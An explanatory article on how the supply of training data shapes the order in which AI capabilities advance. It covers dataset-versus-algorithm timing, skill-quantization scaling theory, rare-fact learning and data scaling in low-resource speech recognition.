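# How the availability of training data shapes which AI capabilities advance first

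## What does it mean to say that data decides which AI capabilities come first?

Modern artificial intelligence systems learn tasks such as translating a sentence or recognising a face from examples, not from rules written by programmers. Programmers write a general learning procedure and run it over a large collection of examples. The procedure tunes the millions or billions of adjustable numbers in a mathematical function, called a model. What the model can do depends on the procedure, the computing power and the examples. Some researchers hold that the examples matter most, and that AI has advanced so unevenly because some kinds of example were plentiful and others hardly existed.

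AI capabilities have advanced unevenly, in an order that does not seem to follow their usefulness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model was right in 50.1% of cases, compared with 90.1% for humans. Robots completed only 12% of real household tasks, although they managed 89.4% on a test in a software simulation. These figures date from the spring of 2026 and will have changed since, but olympiad mathematics still came before housework. Speech recognition in English, computer programming and the prediction of protein structures also matured early, while speech recognition for most of the world's languages came later.

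Researchers call such a profile "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses the word for uneven performance on closely related questions, where a user gets a correct answer to one and a confident but wrong answer to another. The historical puzzle is about a broader unevenness, in when AI became good at whole fields of work.

### What counts as training data

Training data are the recorded examples, or the tasks with feedback, from which a model learns. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained on them in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast general collection of web pages, books and computer code. It acquires whatever skills help it predict the text, without anyone setting it particular tasks.

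Later stages are narrower. One of them, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, got its usual technical name (with "verifiable" for "checkable") from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models. The model receives a task x and writes an answer y. A program v then checks the answer and returns a score, for instance a fixed reward if the final number in a mathematics problem is right and nothing if it is wrong. Training adjusts the model so as to raise, on average, the quantity

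v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference copy from before this stage. KL measures how much the two differ in the answers they tend to give, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty keeps the model from producing strange text that happens to satisfy the checker.

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists typical checks: unit tests, which run code to see whether it behaves correctly, and exact-match answers in mathematics. Training with these checks doesn't require anyone to write out solutions for the model to copy, so the scarce resource becomes tasks that can be checked reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that "reasoning systems", which generate intermediate steps before they answer, had improved most visibly in mathematics, coding and science. Mathematics and coding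 have many such tasks.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Many well-known datasets serve as both training data and benchmark, with researchers training systems on one part and testing them on a part they have held back. This makes the history harder to interpret, because a new dataset gives researchers more training data and a way to measure progress at the same time.

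Data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) credits this split to Herbie Bradley. Quantity means more of what a model already has, such as further encyclopedia articles. Quality means the same skills at a higher standard, as when experts write careful step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. Coverage means skills that are absent from the existing data. Forethought's example of a coverage gap is a model trained on finished financial spreadsheets but never on the process of building one. Another million finished spreadsheets would not close that gap, so a field can have plenty of data and still lack what a model needs to learn.

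### Three claims under one slogan

"Data decides" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that a model acquires a capability only if its training data show or exercise it. A model that did well at something unlike anything in its training would count against this. The AI Index reports a possible example. Across more than 18,000 generated videos, Google DeepMind's video model Veo 3 showed abilities such as simulating buoyancy and solving mazes, without training on those tasks. This counterexample is weaker than it sounds, since the large amount of video used to train the model presumably included many floating objects and perhaps some mazes.

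The necessity claim also runs the opposite risk of becoming so broad that nothing could refute it. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. If "training data" means recorded examples, AlphaZero refutes the claim. If the term includes tasks with feedback, the rules of chess supply unlimited data and the claim survives, but it is much less informative. The amount of data needed is not fixed either. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's cars needed. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI research to close that gap quickly. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, doubts it because much of the relevant skill so far exists only in people's heads. Both could accept that today's methods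 need many examples.

A stronger claim is that capabilities mature in the order in which their data became available. This holds only if data is usually the last ingredient to arrive. A large dataset that sat unused for years until someone found a method for it would count against the claim, as would two tasks whose capabilities arrived in the opposite order from their data. Showing that a capability needs data does not support the claim, because the capability may also need a method that arrives later.

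The most contentious claim sets data against value: the supply of data, rather than the benefit of a capability to society, fixes its place in the queue. Two observations would tell against it. One is a run of valuable capabilities that came early in spite of poor data. The other is subtler. If people reliably produce data wherever a capability would do the most good, then data may predict the order perfectly and still be only the channel through which value acts. (Market demand is a different thing from social value, and it plainly does call data into being: AI companies' spending on outside data has reached billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer.)

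### Examples in the wild

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a 2009 paper by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, is the classic statement of this idea. The three observed that machine learning's biggest successes with language had been speech recognition and translation, which are much harder than sorting documents by topic, a task that extracts only a few bits of information from each document. But people translate every day in European Union institutions and news agencies, and they transcribe speech for television captions. This ordinary work produces matched pairs of input and output, which a learning system needs. People don't label parts of speech in their ordinary work, so researchers had to pay skilled annotators, who were slow and expensive and often disagreed with one another.

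The article also argued that the size of a dataset could make up for its flaws. It compared the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English with a million carefully annotated words, with the word-sequence counts Google released in 2006, which came from a trillion words of unfiltered web text full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences. It also cited work by James Hays and Alexei Efros on filling holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. Their algorithm gave poor results when it had thousands of photographs to draw on, but did quite well with millions.

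This comparison suggests that data influences which capabilities come first, because the harder tasks, which had more data, did better. The argument has two weaknesses. Halevy and colleagues gave no common measure showing that translation had succeeded more than, say, parsing. They also say that the examples exist because the task meets "a real human need", so the comparison cannot separate the effect of need from the effect of data. The argument supports the claim about order much better than the claim about value.

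They also conceded that a method was missing. The web corpus could support a complete model of certain tasks, they wrote, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data". The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, after web text had been available in enormous quantities for over a decade. For fluent general writing, at least, the examples were available early, and the method and the computing power came later.

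### Eighteen years against three

The best-known attempt to quantify the idea is *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay published by Edge in 2016 and written by Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist. For each of six celebrated advances, he looked at how long beforehand the key algorithm and the key dataset had appeared.

| Advance | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
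|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects in images, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

On average, the breakthroughs came about 18 years after the algorithm and a little under three years after the dataset. In the speech row, the algorithm was a variant of the hidden Markov model, a statistical technique for inferring a hidden sequence (the words) from an observed one (the sounds), which Wissner-Gross dated to 1984. Recordings of people reading Wall Street Journal articles and other texts became available in 1991, and success followed in 1994. This timing suggests that a lack of recordings had been holding back progress.

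The result in the GoogLeNet row depends on how the algorithm is dated. The table starts from the convolutional neural network, a design that scans an image for local patterns, which dates from 1989. ImageNet, with roughly 1.5 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories, dates on his count from 2010. Those dates make the row look even stronger, but one could as well start from AlexNet, the much deeper convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The algorithm is then two years old and the dataset four, and the row supports the opposite conclusion. The table dates algorithms by a distant ancestor and datasets by a recent edition. Watson's documents came largely from Wikipedia and its sister projects, and count as one year old because they had been updated the year before. If they are dated from Wikipedia's opening in 2001, the Watson gap becomes ten years and the dataset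 average rises from 2.7 to 4.2, which still leaves a smaller difference between datasets and algorithms.

All six algorithms date from between 1983 and 1992, while the advances run from 1994 to 2015, so the gap between algorithm and advance grows almost automatically down the table. This pattern is consistent with the view that good methods already existed and lacked only data, but it is equally consistent with the view that they lacked faster computers, which the table leaves out. In *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Gupta (2017) credited the progress of computer vision since 2012 to deeper models, computing power and labelled images together, and noted that the datasets had not grown in step with the other two.

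A more serious problem is that the six cases were all chosen from successes. Suppose researchers had built datasets for twenty tasks, and five led to a breakthrough within three years while the other fifteen led nowhere. A list of breakthroughs would contain only the five, and would show the same short gap between dataset and breakthrough. To learn whether datasets bring capabilities forward, one would have to start from the datasets, including the forgotten ones, and count how many were followed by breakthroughs.

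Causation may also run the other way. People build a dataset when they think a problem is ready to be solved, so a short gap between a dataset and an advance could reflect good judgement about what was about to work anyway. *Datasets*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, observes that people often build datasets based on an intuitive sense of the field's technical challenges. It gives the example of the ImageNet competition, where 118 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds. Vision researchers at the time were keen to work on telling many similar classes apart.

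The same chapter gives an example that partly supports Wissner-Gross. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings and offered a million dollars for better predictions. The contest showed the value of matrix factorisation, which explains ratings by a few hidden traits of viewers and films. Researchers had proposed the technique for search in 1990 and for film recommendation in 1998, but nobody had seen clearly that it beat the alternatives. So an old algorithm's advantage did go unrecognised until a dataset became available, though part of what the dataset supplied was a leaderboard that people trusted.

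Wissner-Gross presented his conclusion as a hypothesis and forecast that existing algorithms and hardware might, with the right datasets, soon pass standardised examinations or write long creative works. Machines now do both, but they use transformers, which nobody had published in 2016, when he made the forecast. Their success is therefore little evidence for or against his hypothesis.

### The frontier as a map of its data

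Later writers applied the argument to language models. Jack Morris, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, matched four breakthroughs with four new sources of data. Deep networks made it possible to learn from ImageNet, and transformers did the same for the text of the web. Chatbots came from training on human ratings of answers, and reasoning models learned from automatic checkers. He argued that if nobody had invented the transformer, some other design would have learned much the same from the same text. He cited as evidence researchers who spent about a year adjusting a rival architecture until it performed roughly as well as a transformer on the same data. That suggests designs are interchangeable once they exist. But it is weak evidence about timing, and the year of adjustment shows that a workable design takes labour too.

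Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, makes the most general version of this claim in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*. He argues that models do well on the tasks they train on and are fragile elsewhere, so each gap in their abilities traces back to a gap in their data. Early language models could write recipes and advertisements, which are common online, but could not program or do mathematics, because good examples were sparse in raw web pages. Programming improved once developers trained models on the large public record of software work. For mathematics, developers searched the web for university exercises and added machine-written problems. Qwen2.5-Math's developers collected up to a trillion tokens (word fragments) of such material. Science lags, he argues, because published papers are the end product, while failed experiments and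 discussions among colleagues rarely reach any dataset. In Forethought's terms, scientific data has quantity but lacks coverage. Von Werra adds that a computer cannot confirm a laboratory result the way it can check a calculation.

This account explains more than a table of milestones does, because it gives reasons for the gaps as well as the successes. However, some of its details complicate the claim that data determines which capabilities come first. Von Werra writes that the field turned to mathematics because models were quickly exhausting the programming benchmarks, and mathematical data became abundant after that. He also describes distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Once a single model can reason well, its written reasoning becomes cheap training data for other developers, so abundant data can be a result of a capability as well as a cause.

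Ease of testing could also explain why some capabilities come first, and it fits many of the same cases. Von Werra insists that AI succeeds at programming because the data is rich, not because the problems are tidily structured, but programs are also unusually easy to test. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), which traces AI's uneven performance to mental abilities that standard training data fail to capture, argues that progress concentrates where training data "and evaluation metrics" are rich. Programming and mathematics have both, so we can't tell from either field which one caused the progress. Cases with only one are more informative, such as a game with perfect scoring and no recorded play, or a profession with a great many documents and no agreed way to mark them.

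## Why does a model learn the well-documented skills first?

A single training run isolates the effect of data better than a comparison between fields of work, which also differ in methods, funding and ease of testing. In a training run, one network learns common and rare skills from the same stream of text, with the same learning procedure and budget. If it masters the common ones first, their frequency is the most likely reason. Fairly simple mathematics can explain why this should happen and how strong the effect should be.

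### The data scaling law

During pretraining, developers track a number called the loss. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when the token that actually follows had a low probability. The average loss over a large test text falls in a regular way as the training collection grows. For a model big enough that its size is not the limit,

loss = E + B/D^β

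Here D is the amount of training data, usually in tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of data removes, because language is partly unpredictable. Someone with perfect English still can't guess a stranger's phone number. The second term is the reducible loss. B sets its size, and β sets how quickly more data shrinks it. (The full version, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, has a third term that shrinks as the model gets larger.) When β is small, reducing the loss takes much more data. If β were 0.3, halving the reducible loss would take about ten times as much data, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase.

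This formula describes an average and doesn't show which skills improve. The average could fall smoothly because all the model's skills improve gradually together, or because the model learns separate skills one after another. Only in the second case can the training data affect the order in which the model learns them.

### A queue of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out the second possibility. They assumed that knowledge comes in separate units, which they called quanta, and that a model either has a given unit or lacks it. A unit might be a single fact or a routine such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Rank these skills by how often they help to predict the next token, with k = 1 for the most useful. The share of training samples in which skill k helps is then

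p_k ∝ k^−(1+α)

where α is a positive number. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, with a few very common words and a great many rare ones.

The other main assumption is a threshold: the model learns a skill once the training data contain about τ examples of it. A collection of D samples contains about D · p_k examples of skill k. The rarest skill that the model learns, number n, is the one that just reaches the threshold:

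D · p_n = τ, and therefore n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α))

The model has every skill more common than this one and lacks all the rarer ones. The reducible loss comes from the skills it lacks. Adding up p_k for every k above n gives a total proportional to n^−α, and putting in the expression for n gives

reducible loss ∝ D^(−α/(1+α))

This is the same scaling law, with β = α/(1+α) and E as the loss of a model that has every skill. If α is 0.4, a model trained on ten times as much data learns about five times as many skills, and its reducible loss falls by roughly half. The loss curve can therefore be smooth even though the model learns many skills at separate points, starting with the most common.

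Suppose, for illustration, that τ is 100,000 and each document counts as one sample. A model then needs a billion documents to learn a skill that appears in 1 document in 10,000, and a trillion to learn one that appears in 1 in 10 million. The billion-document collection would contain only 100 examples of the rarer skill. Adding 100,000 purpose-written examples would enlarge that collection by only 0.01%, but would give the model as many examples of the skill as a thousandfold increase in general text. A small targeted dataset can therefore change the order in which capabilities arrive.

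The relevant frequency is how often a skill helps with prediction, which can be very different from the number of documents about the subject. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast capabilities by estimating this frequency, but for most professional skills nobody has a ready way to estimate it.

### How well the model fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits held an odd or an even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies in the training data followed the power law with α = 0.4, so some were far more common than others. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Performance on each subtask improved suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts.

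"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested real language using Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that performance on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. The paper suggests that most predictions draw on several skills at once, but acknowledges that learning might simply be gradual. The researchers also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions into clusters that seemed to use the same internal machinery, and checked whether cluster sizes followed the expected power law. The theory implied a slope of −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The results agree within that uncertainty, but many other theories would also fit within so wide a margin.

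Later theoretical work keeps the power law but questions the rest of the quantization model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with longer training. The paper proposes an alternative in which finishing one skill triggers learning of the next. This seems to fit published results better, though it also fails in some cases.

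Michaud and colleagues treated skills as independent, but acknowledged that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, might be more realistic. A hierarchy would change the illustration above, because 100,000 examples of an advanced skill would help little if the model still lacked the more basic skills it requires.

### Rare facts, rare pictures and planted tasks

In the best-known test of factual knowledge in language models, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) took quiz questions with known answers and searched the pretraining datasets for documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. This held for several sets of questions, several datasets and models of up to 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The relationship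 was causal, not just a correlation that might arise because famous subjects may be easier to guess. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer rarely documented questions competitively.

Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied the same question for images. They counted how often concepts appeared in five collections of captioned pictures, one of which held about 400 million, and compared the counts with performance on 17 classification tests, two retrieval tests and a range of image generators. The classification tests were "zero-shot", meaning that the models had no special training on the categories, which included birds, flowers, cars and aircraft. Performance still depended on how often each concept had appeared in pretraining, and each equal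 step of improvement needed several times as many examples as the one before. A strict threshold would produce a jump, so this gradual rise fits better if recognising a kind of bird draws on many smaller skills, each with its own frequency.

Both studies used models that are now old. More recent work tests the mechanism more directly, though still on open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added two artificial tasks to ordinary pretraining text at frequencies they chose. The tasks were comparing quantities and modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Of the five model sizes they trained, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger ones learned the tasks when they were rare. Since the researchers set the frequencies themselves, fame or intrinsic ease can't explain the result.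 The experiment also shows that the frequency a model needs to learn a skill falls as the model gets larger.

A model can also learn to answer from how often a name appears in its training text instead of from the relevant facts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracked OLMo-2, an open language model, as it learned to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger or which of two people was born later. On seven of nine such tasks, name frequency was the main influence on the answers of a 1-billion-parameter version throughout its first 1,000 training steps. Well-documented subjects are therefore the first to get confident answers, but early in training some of those answers reflect only how familiar the names are.

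### What loosens the link

In the formula for the number of skills learned, the amount of data D and the threshold τ appear only as the ratio D/τ. Halving τ, the number of examples a model needs to learn a skill, therefore has the same effect as doubling the data. Better sample efficiency means a lower τ. If τ falls by the same factor for every skill, the model learns them all sooner but in the same order. The order can change only if something helps some skills more than others.

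Today's AI systems still need many examples to learn a skill well. Forethought notes that models know the transformer so well because they trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code that use it, and that the original paper alone would not have been enough. If an AI system invented a new technique tomorrow, no such material would exist. Developers could generate it, but models often learn less from synthetic text than from human writing.

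Transfer between skills can change the order in which a model learns them. If a rare skill shares most of its parts with common ones, the model may need only a few examples of the parts that are new. It is unclear how much this happens in practice. In the online discussion of an essay by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, one commenter said that Anthropic's Claude models were getting better at Pokémon without having trained on it. This is modest evidence, because the web has many Pokémon guides and companies say little about their training data. Forethought judges that what models learn through reinforcement learning still transfers to other tasks only to a limited extent. It expects that automating AI research may require data for most parts of the work, including good judgement about which experiments to run.

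Repeating examples costs less than collecting new ones, but it doesn't work as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, point out that a developer who filters a collection very strictly must train on what remains dozens of times. This produces worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. A model probably learns less from a thousand examples shown a hundred times each than from 100,000 different ones.

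When a fact is rare in the training data, a model can look it up instead. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval, which lets a model consult documents while it answers, made it less dependent on its pretraining data. A single document containing the fact can then be enough, if the system finds it. A skill such as surgery or negotiation is harder to look up. Where a computer can check the answers, a model can practise without recorded examples.

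### Better data or better algorithms?

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in computing power and a remainder that they call algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the remainder from more than 200 evaluations of models dating from 2012 to 2023. The computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly five to 14 months), which is a factor of about 2.8 a year. The remainder includes anything that reduced the computing power needed, not only better algorithms.

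Millidge argues that much of the progress in language models came from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that, he says, has practically the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3's developers used more data, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks test. Millidge guesses that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody measures. If he is right, much of the progress was in the skills for which developers chose to supply data.

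Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. As evidence, he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This conflicts with Millidge's view less than it seems to, because Kaplan is contrasting algorithms with the computing power of a training run, and better data also lets a developer do more with the same computing power. Kaplan does not separate improvements in data from improvements in algorithms, as Millidge does. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource, partly because developers need so much of it for synthetic data and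 reinforcement learning. Some of that computing power therefore goes into making training data, which brings his view closer to Millidge's.

Kaplan's figures also show that pretraining loss doesn't reflect some gains in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Kaplan credits reinforcement learning for such gains. The figures don't settle the dispute with Millidge, because reinforcement learning is an algorithm but also needs a supply of tasks.

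Millidge proposed a direct test that holds computing power fixed and trains old and new model designs on old and new data. Patel and Han did this for pretraining, with public model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. With 10^19 operations of training compute, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so newer data helped old designs too.

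This experiment is the best evidence for Millidge's view, but it used very little compute by current standards, millions of times less than 10^26 operations. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also argue that model research's main achievement was making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure.

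Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to take the second point seriously. It cites experiments in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating that trend to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, but nobody tested the several orders of magnitude in between. A coauthor of those experiments, replying in the discussion of Millidge's essay, warned that they measured loss and could not show how much improvements in data had contributed to capabilities. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, or a little under twofold a year. That is less than the 2.8-fold a year estimated by Ho and colleagues, and algorithms that help mainly at large scale could account for some of the difference. Epoch AI concludes that both explanations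 matter and that neither is clearly sufficient alone.

The order in which capabilities advance depends more on how progress is split between algorithms and data than on the total amount of progress. A better general algorithm lowers the threshold for many skills at once, while better data improves the skills that someone has chosen to collect examples of. OpenAI's recent results show how hard it is for outsiders to tell the two apart. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the company's pretraining loss, measured on a fixed sample of its own code, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. New algorithms may well be responsible, but a developer could also lower the loss by adding more and better code to its training data.

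## How closely does speech recognition follow the supply of transcribed speech?

Speech recognition, the task of turning recorded speech into text, provides something close to a natural experiment on the effect of data. The task is the same in Yoruba and English, and developers use the same kinds of model for both, but English has far more transcribed recordings. Comparisons between languages are imperfect because languages with many recordings also tend to have settled spelling and a lot of written text, which may make them easier to transcribe. Studies that add or remove data for a single language avoid this problem, so they are stronger evidence.

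Researchers measure speech recognition with two error rates. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript, so it can exceed 100% if a model writes a lot of text that nobody said. The character error rate is the same calculation for letters and is usually much lower, since one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong.

English had an early lead partly because researchers had commissioned recordings of it. In the early 1990s these were mostly of people reading prepared text, such as the Wall Street Journal articles in Wissner-Gross's table. Later collections relied on by-product data, which people had created for their own purposes. LibriSpeech (2015) matched audiobooks with the text of the books. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, mostly from the web, and lists 99 languages. *The Limits of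 Data Scaling* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) notes, citing Whisper's developers among others, that much of the difference in performance between languages is associated with the amount of training data. *WorldSpeech* (Asonitis, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) counts 96 languages in Whisper's multilingual data, of which only 35 had at least 50 hours.

### Sixteen hundred languages

The widest comparison comes from Meta, which released a system for more than 1,600 languages in November 2025. No speech recognition system had covered over 500 of them before. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, sorted the languages by hours of transcribed speech in the training data and reported these results for their largest model:

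| Transcribed speech | Languages | Average character error | Languages with error below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | under 5% | 95% |
| Under 10 hours | 549 | 18.0% | 36% |

The last row covers 546 of the 549 languages. Keren and colleagues mention a 5% threshold in their text, but the counts in their table are for languages with error below 10%.

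Languages with under 10 hours did far worse, as one would expect if data were the constraint. More surprisingly, the middle group did about as well as the top one. Extra hours may matter less after the first ten or so, but the groups also differ in the kind of speech they contain. A large share of Meta's data, covering over 1,000 languages, consists of recordings of a handful of people reading religious texts aloud in good conditions. These recordings average about 40 hours a language, which would put most of the languages in the middle group. The recordings that Meta commissioned for the project average just under 10 hours a language and contain spontaneous speech, often with background noise. One version of the largest model got 3.1% of characters wrong on the religious readings and 20.8% on the commissioned recordings. The table therefore mixes the effect of having little data with the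 effect of harder speech.

An experiment in the same paper separates the two better. Keren and colleagues trained one model with the recordings that Meta had newly commissioned or funded and another without them, then tested both on held-out recordings of the same kind. For languages found nowhere else in the data, the new recordings cut character error from 47.0% to 22.6%. For 13 languages that the older collections already included, error fell even further, from 39.5% to 11.5%. Little of the older data for those 13 languages resembled ordinary speech, so they had lacked coverage, in the first section's sense, as well as quantity.

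Even among languages with similar amounts of data, results varied widely. Keren and colleagues also trained separate models for 11 languages with five to ten hours of data each. The best character error rate was 1.6% for Puno Quechua, with 9.9 hours, and about 29% for Eloyi, a Nigerian language with 7.6 hours.

### Learning from audio without transcripts

Ten hours of transcribed speech would once have been far too little. Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) note in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* that older statistical systems typically needed hundreds of hours, carefully transcribed, for even modest results. The requirement fell because models can now learn most of what they need from untranscribed audio.

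Meta's model first trained on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed audio. The training procedure hides short stretches of a recording, and the model must pick the sound that belongs in each gap from among 100 decoys taken from elsewhere in the same recording. To do this well, it must learn which sounds speech contains and how they follow one another. It then needs transcripts only to learn how those sounds are written in a particular language.

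In one of Meta's examples, a model that had never trained on transcribed German wrote "vas comt als nekstes", a phonetically correct misspelling of "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"). Another version of the model, given a few transcribed German recordings to consult, made only one mistake, writing "komt" for "kommt". Across 32 languages that Meta had left out of the transcribed data, ten such examples brought average character error down to 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the best model without examples. This is still much worse than ordinary training achieves, but ten sentences take almost no effort to collect.

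Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, measured how much pretraining helps. He trained 24 models on 50 languages with little data, using at most 1,000 short clips, or about 98 minutes of speech, per language on average. The best model reached a character error rate of 9.5%. When he trained some of the same designs from scratch on the same clips, their error rates were at least 60 percentage points higher than those of the pretrained versions. He did not tune the settings of the models trained from scratch, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller, but 82 hours of speech in total is far too little to learn speech recognition without pretraining.

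Some transcripts are still necessary, and for many languages someone has to pay for them. Meta aimed to record ten native speakers for an hour each in 350 to 400 languages and ended up with 348 languages. Local organisations recruited and paid the speakers, who were recorded answering questions. Some speakers were less comfortable writing their language than speaking it, so typists transcribed the recordings or someone later digitised handwritten notes. Spelling often varied between transcribers because the language had no agreed standard. Meta left out languages without an established writing system, and more recordings alone would not allow a system that outputs text to cover them.

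### What it costs to halve the error

To measure the effect of additional hours on a single language, Akera and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper (trained it further) on between one and 1,400 hours of transcribed speech in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. They tested every version on the same 1,000 recordings. The word error rate fell from 12.5% with 50 hours to 9.82% with 200, 8.24% with 500, 7.65% with 1,000 and 7.14% with all 1,400.

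If error follows a power law, like the reducible loss in the previous section, then it is proportional to D^−β, where D is the number of hours. The results for 200 and 1,400 hours give

β = ln(9.82/7.14) / ln(1,400/200) ≈ 0.16

Halving the error then takes 2^(1/β) times as much data, or roughly 70 times. Starting from 1,400 hours, that would be close to 100,000 hours of Kinyarwanda, more than WorldSpeech contains for all 76 of its languages.

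Two points give only a rough estimate. The step from 500 to 1,000 hours implies that halving the error would take over 600 times as much data, while the step from 1,000 to 1,400 implies about 30 times. But a line fitted through all seven results from 50 hours upwards gives nearly the same exponent as the first calculation, 0.165. The formula also assumes that error can fall to zero. If some errors come from mumbled words or mistakes in the reference transcripts, no amount of data would remove them. *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (2025) fits a similar power law to very different recordings, with a second term for model size, and the fitted law's predictions closely match the measured errors.

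The first hours of transcribed speech reduced errors much more. Going from one hour to 50 cut the word error rate from 47.6% to 12.5%. Collecting a modest dataset for a neglected language is therefore far more worthwhile than adding another thousand hours for a language that already has a thousand.

The exponent describes one set of recordings, though, and other Kinyarwanda recordings gave very different results. Akera and colleagues trained and tested on clean recordings with little variety among speakers. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), which covers 13 languages, Whisper's word error on Kinyarwanda was still 32.4% after training on 200 hours of speech, more than three times as high as in Akera and colleagues' tests. Word error on Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, stayed above 30% even with 100 hours. Akera and colleagues got a median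 word error of 26.3% with 270 hours of Kikuyu, which is related to Kinyarwanda. Of the worst Kikuyu results they examined, 39% had noisy or unclear reference transcripts, so some of the apparent errors may have been faults in those transcripts.

WorldSpeech tests the effect of new data on more languages. Asonitis and colleagues collected 65,000 hours from parliaments, broadcasters and audiobooks, nearly all of it by-product data, and fine-tuned a version of Whisper on each language separately. Word error fell in all 21 languages they tested, by 60.8% on average. On an independent test of read sentences in 16 of those languages, it fell by an average of 58.3%, so the improvement was not just due to adaptation to parliamentary speech. As with Kinyarwanda, the gains were steepest in the first 200 hours of data and tailed off after 500.

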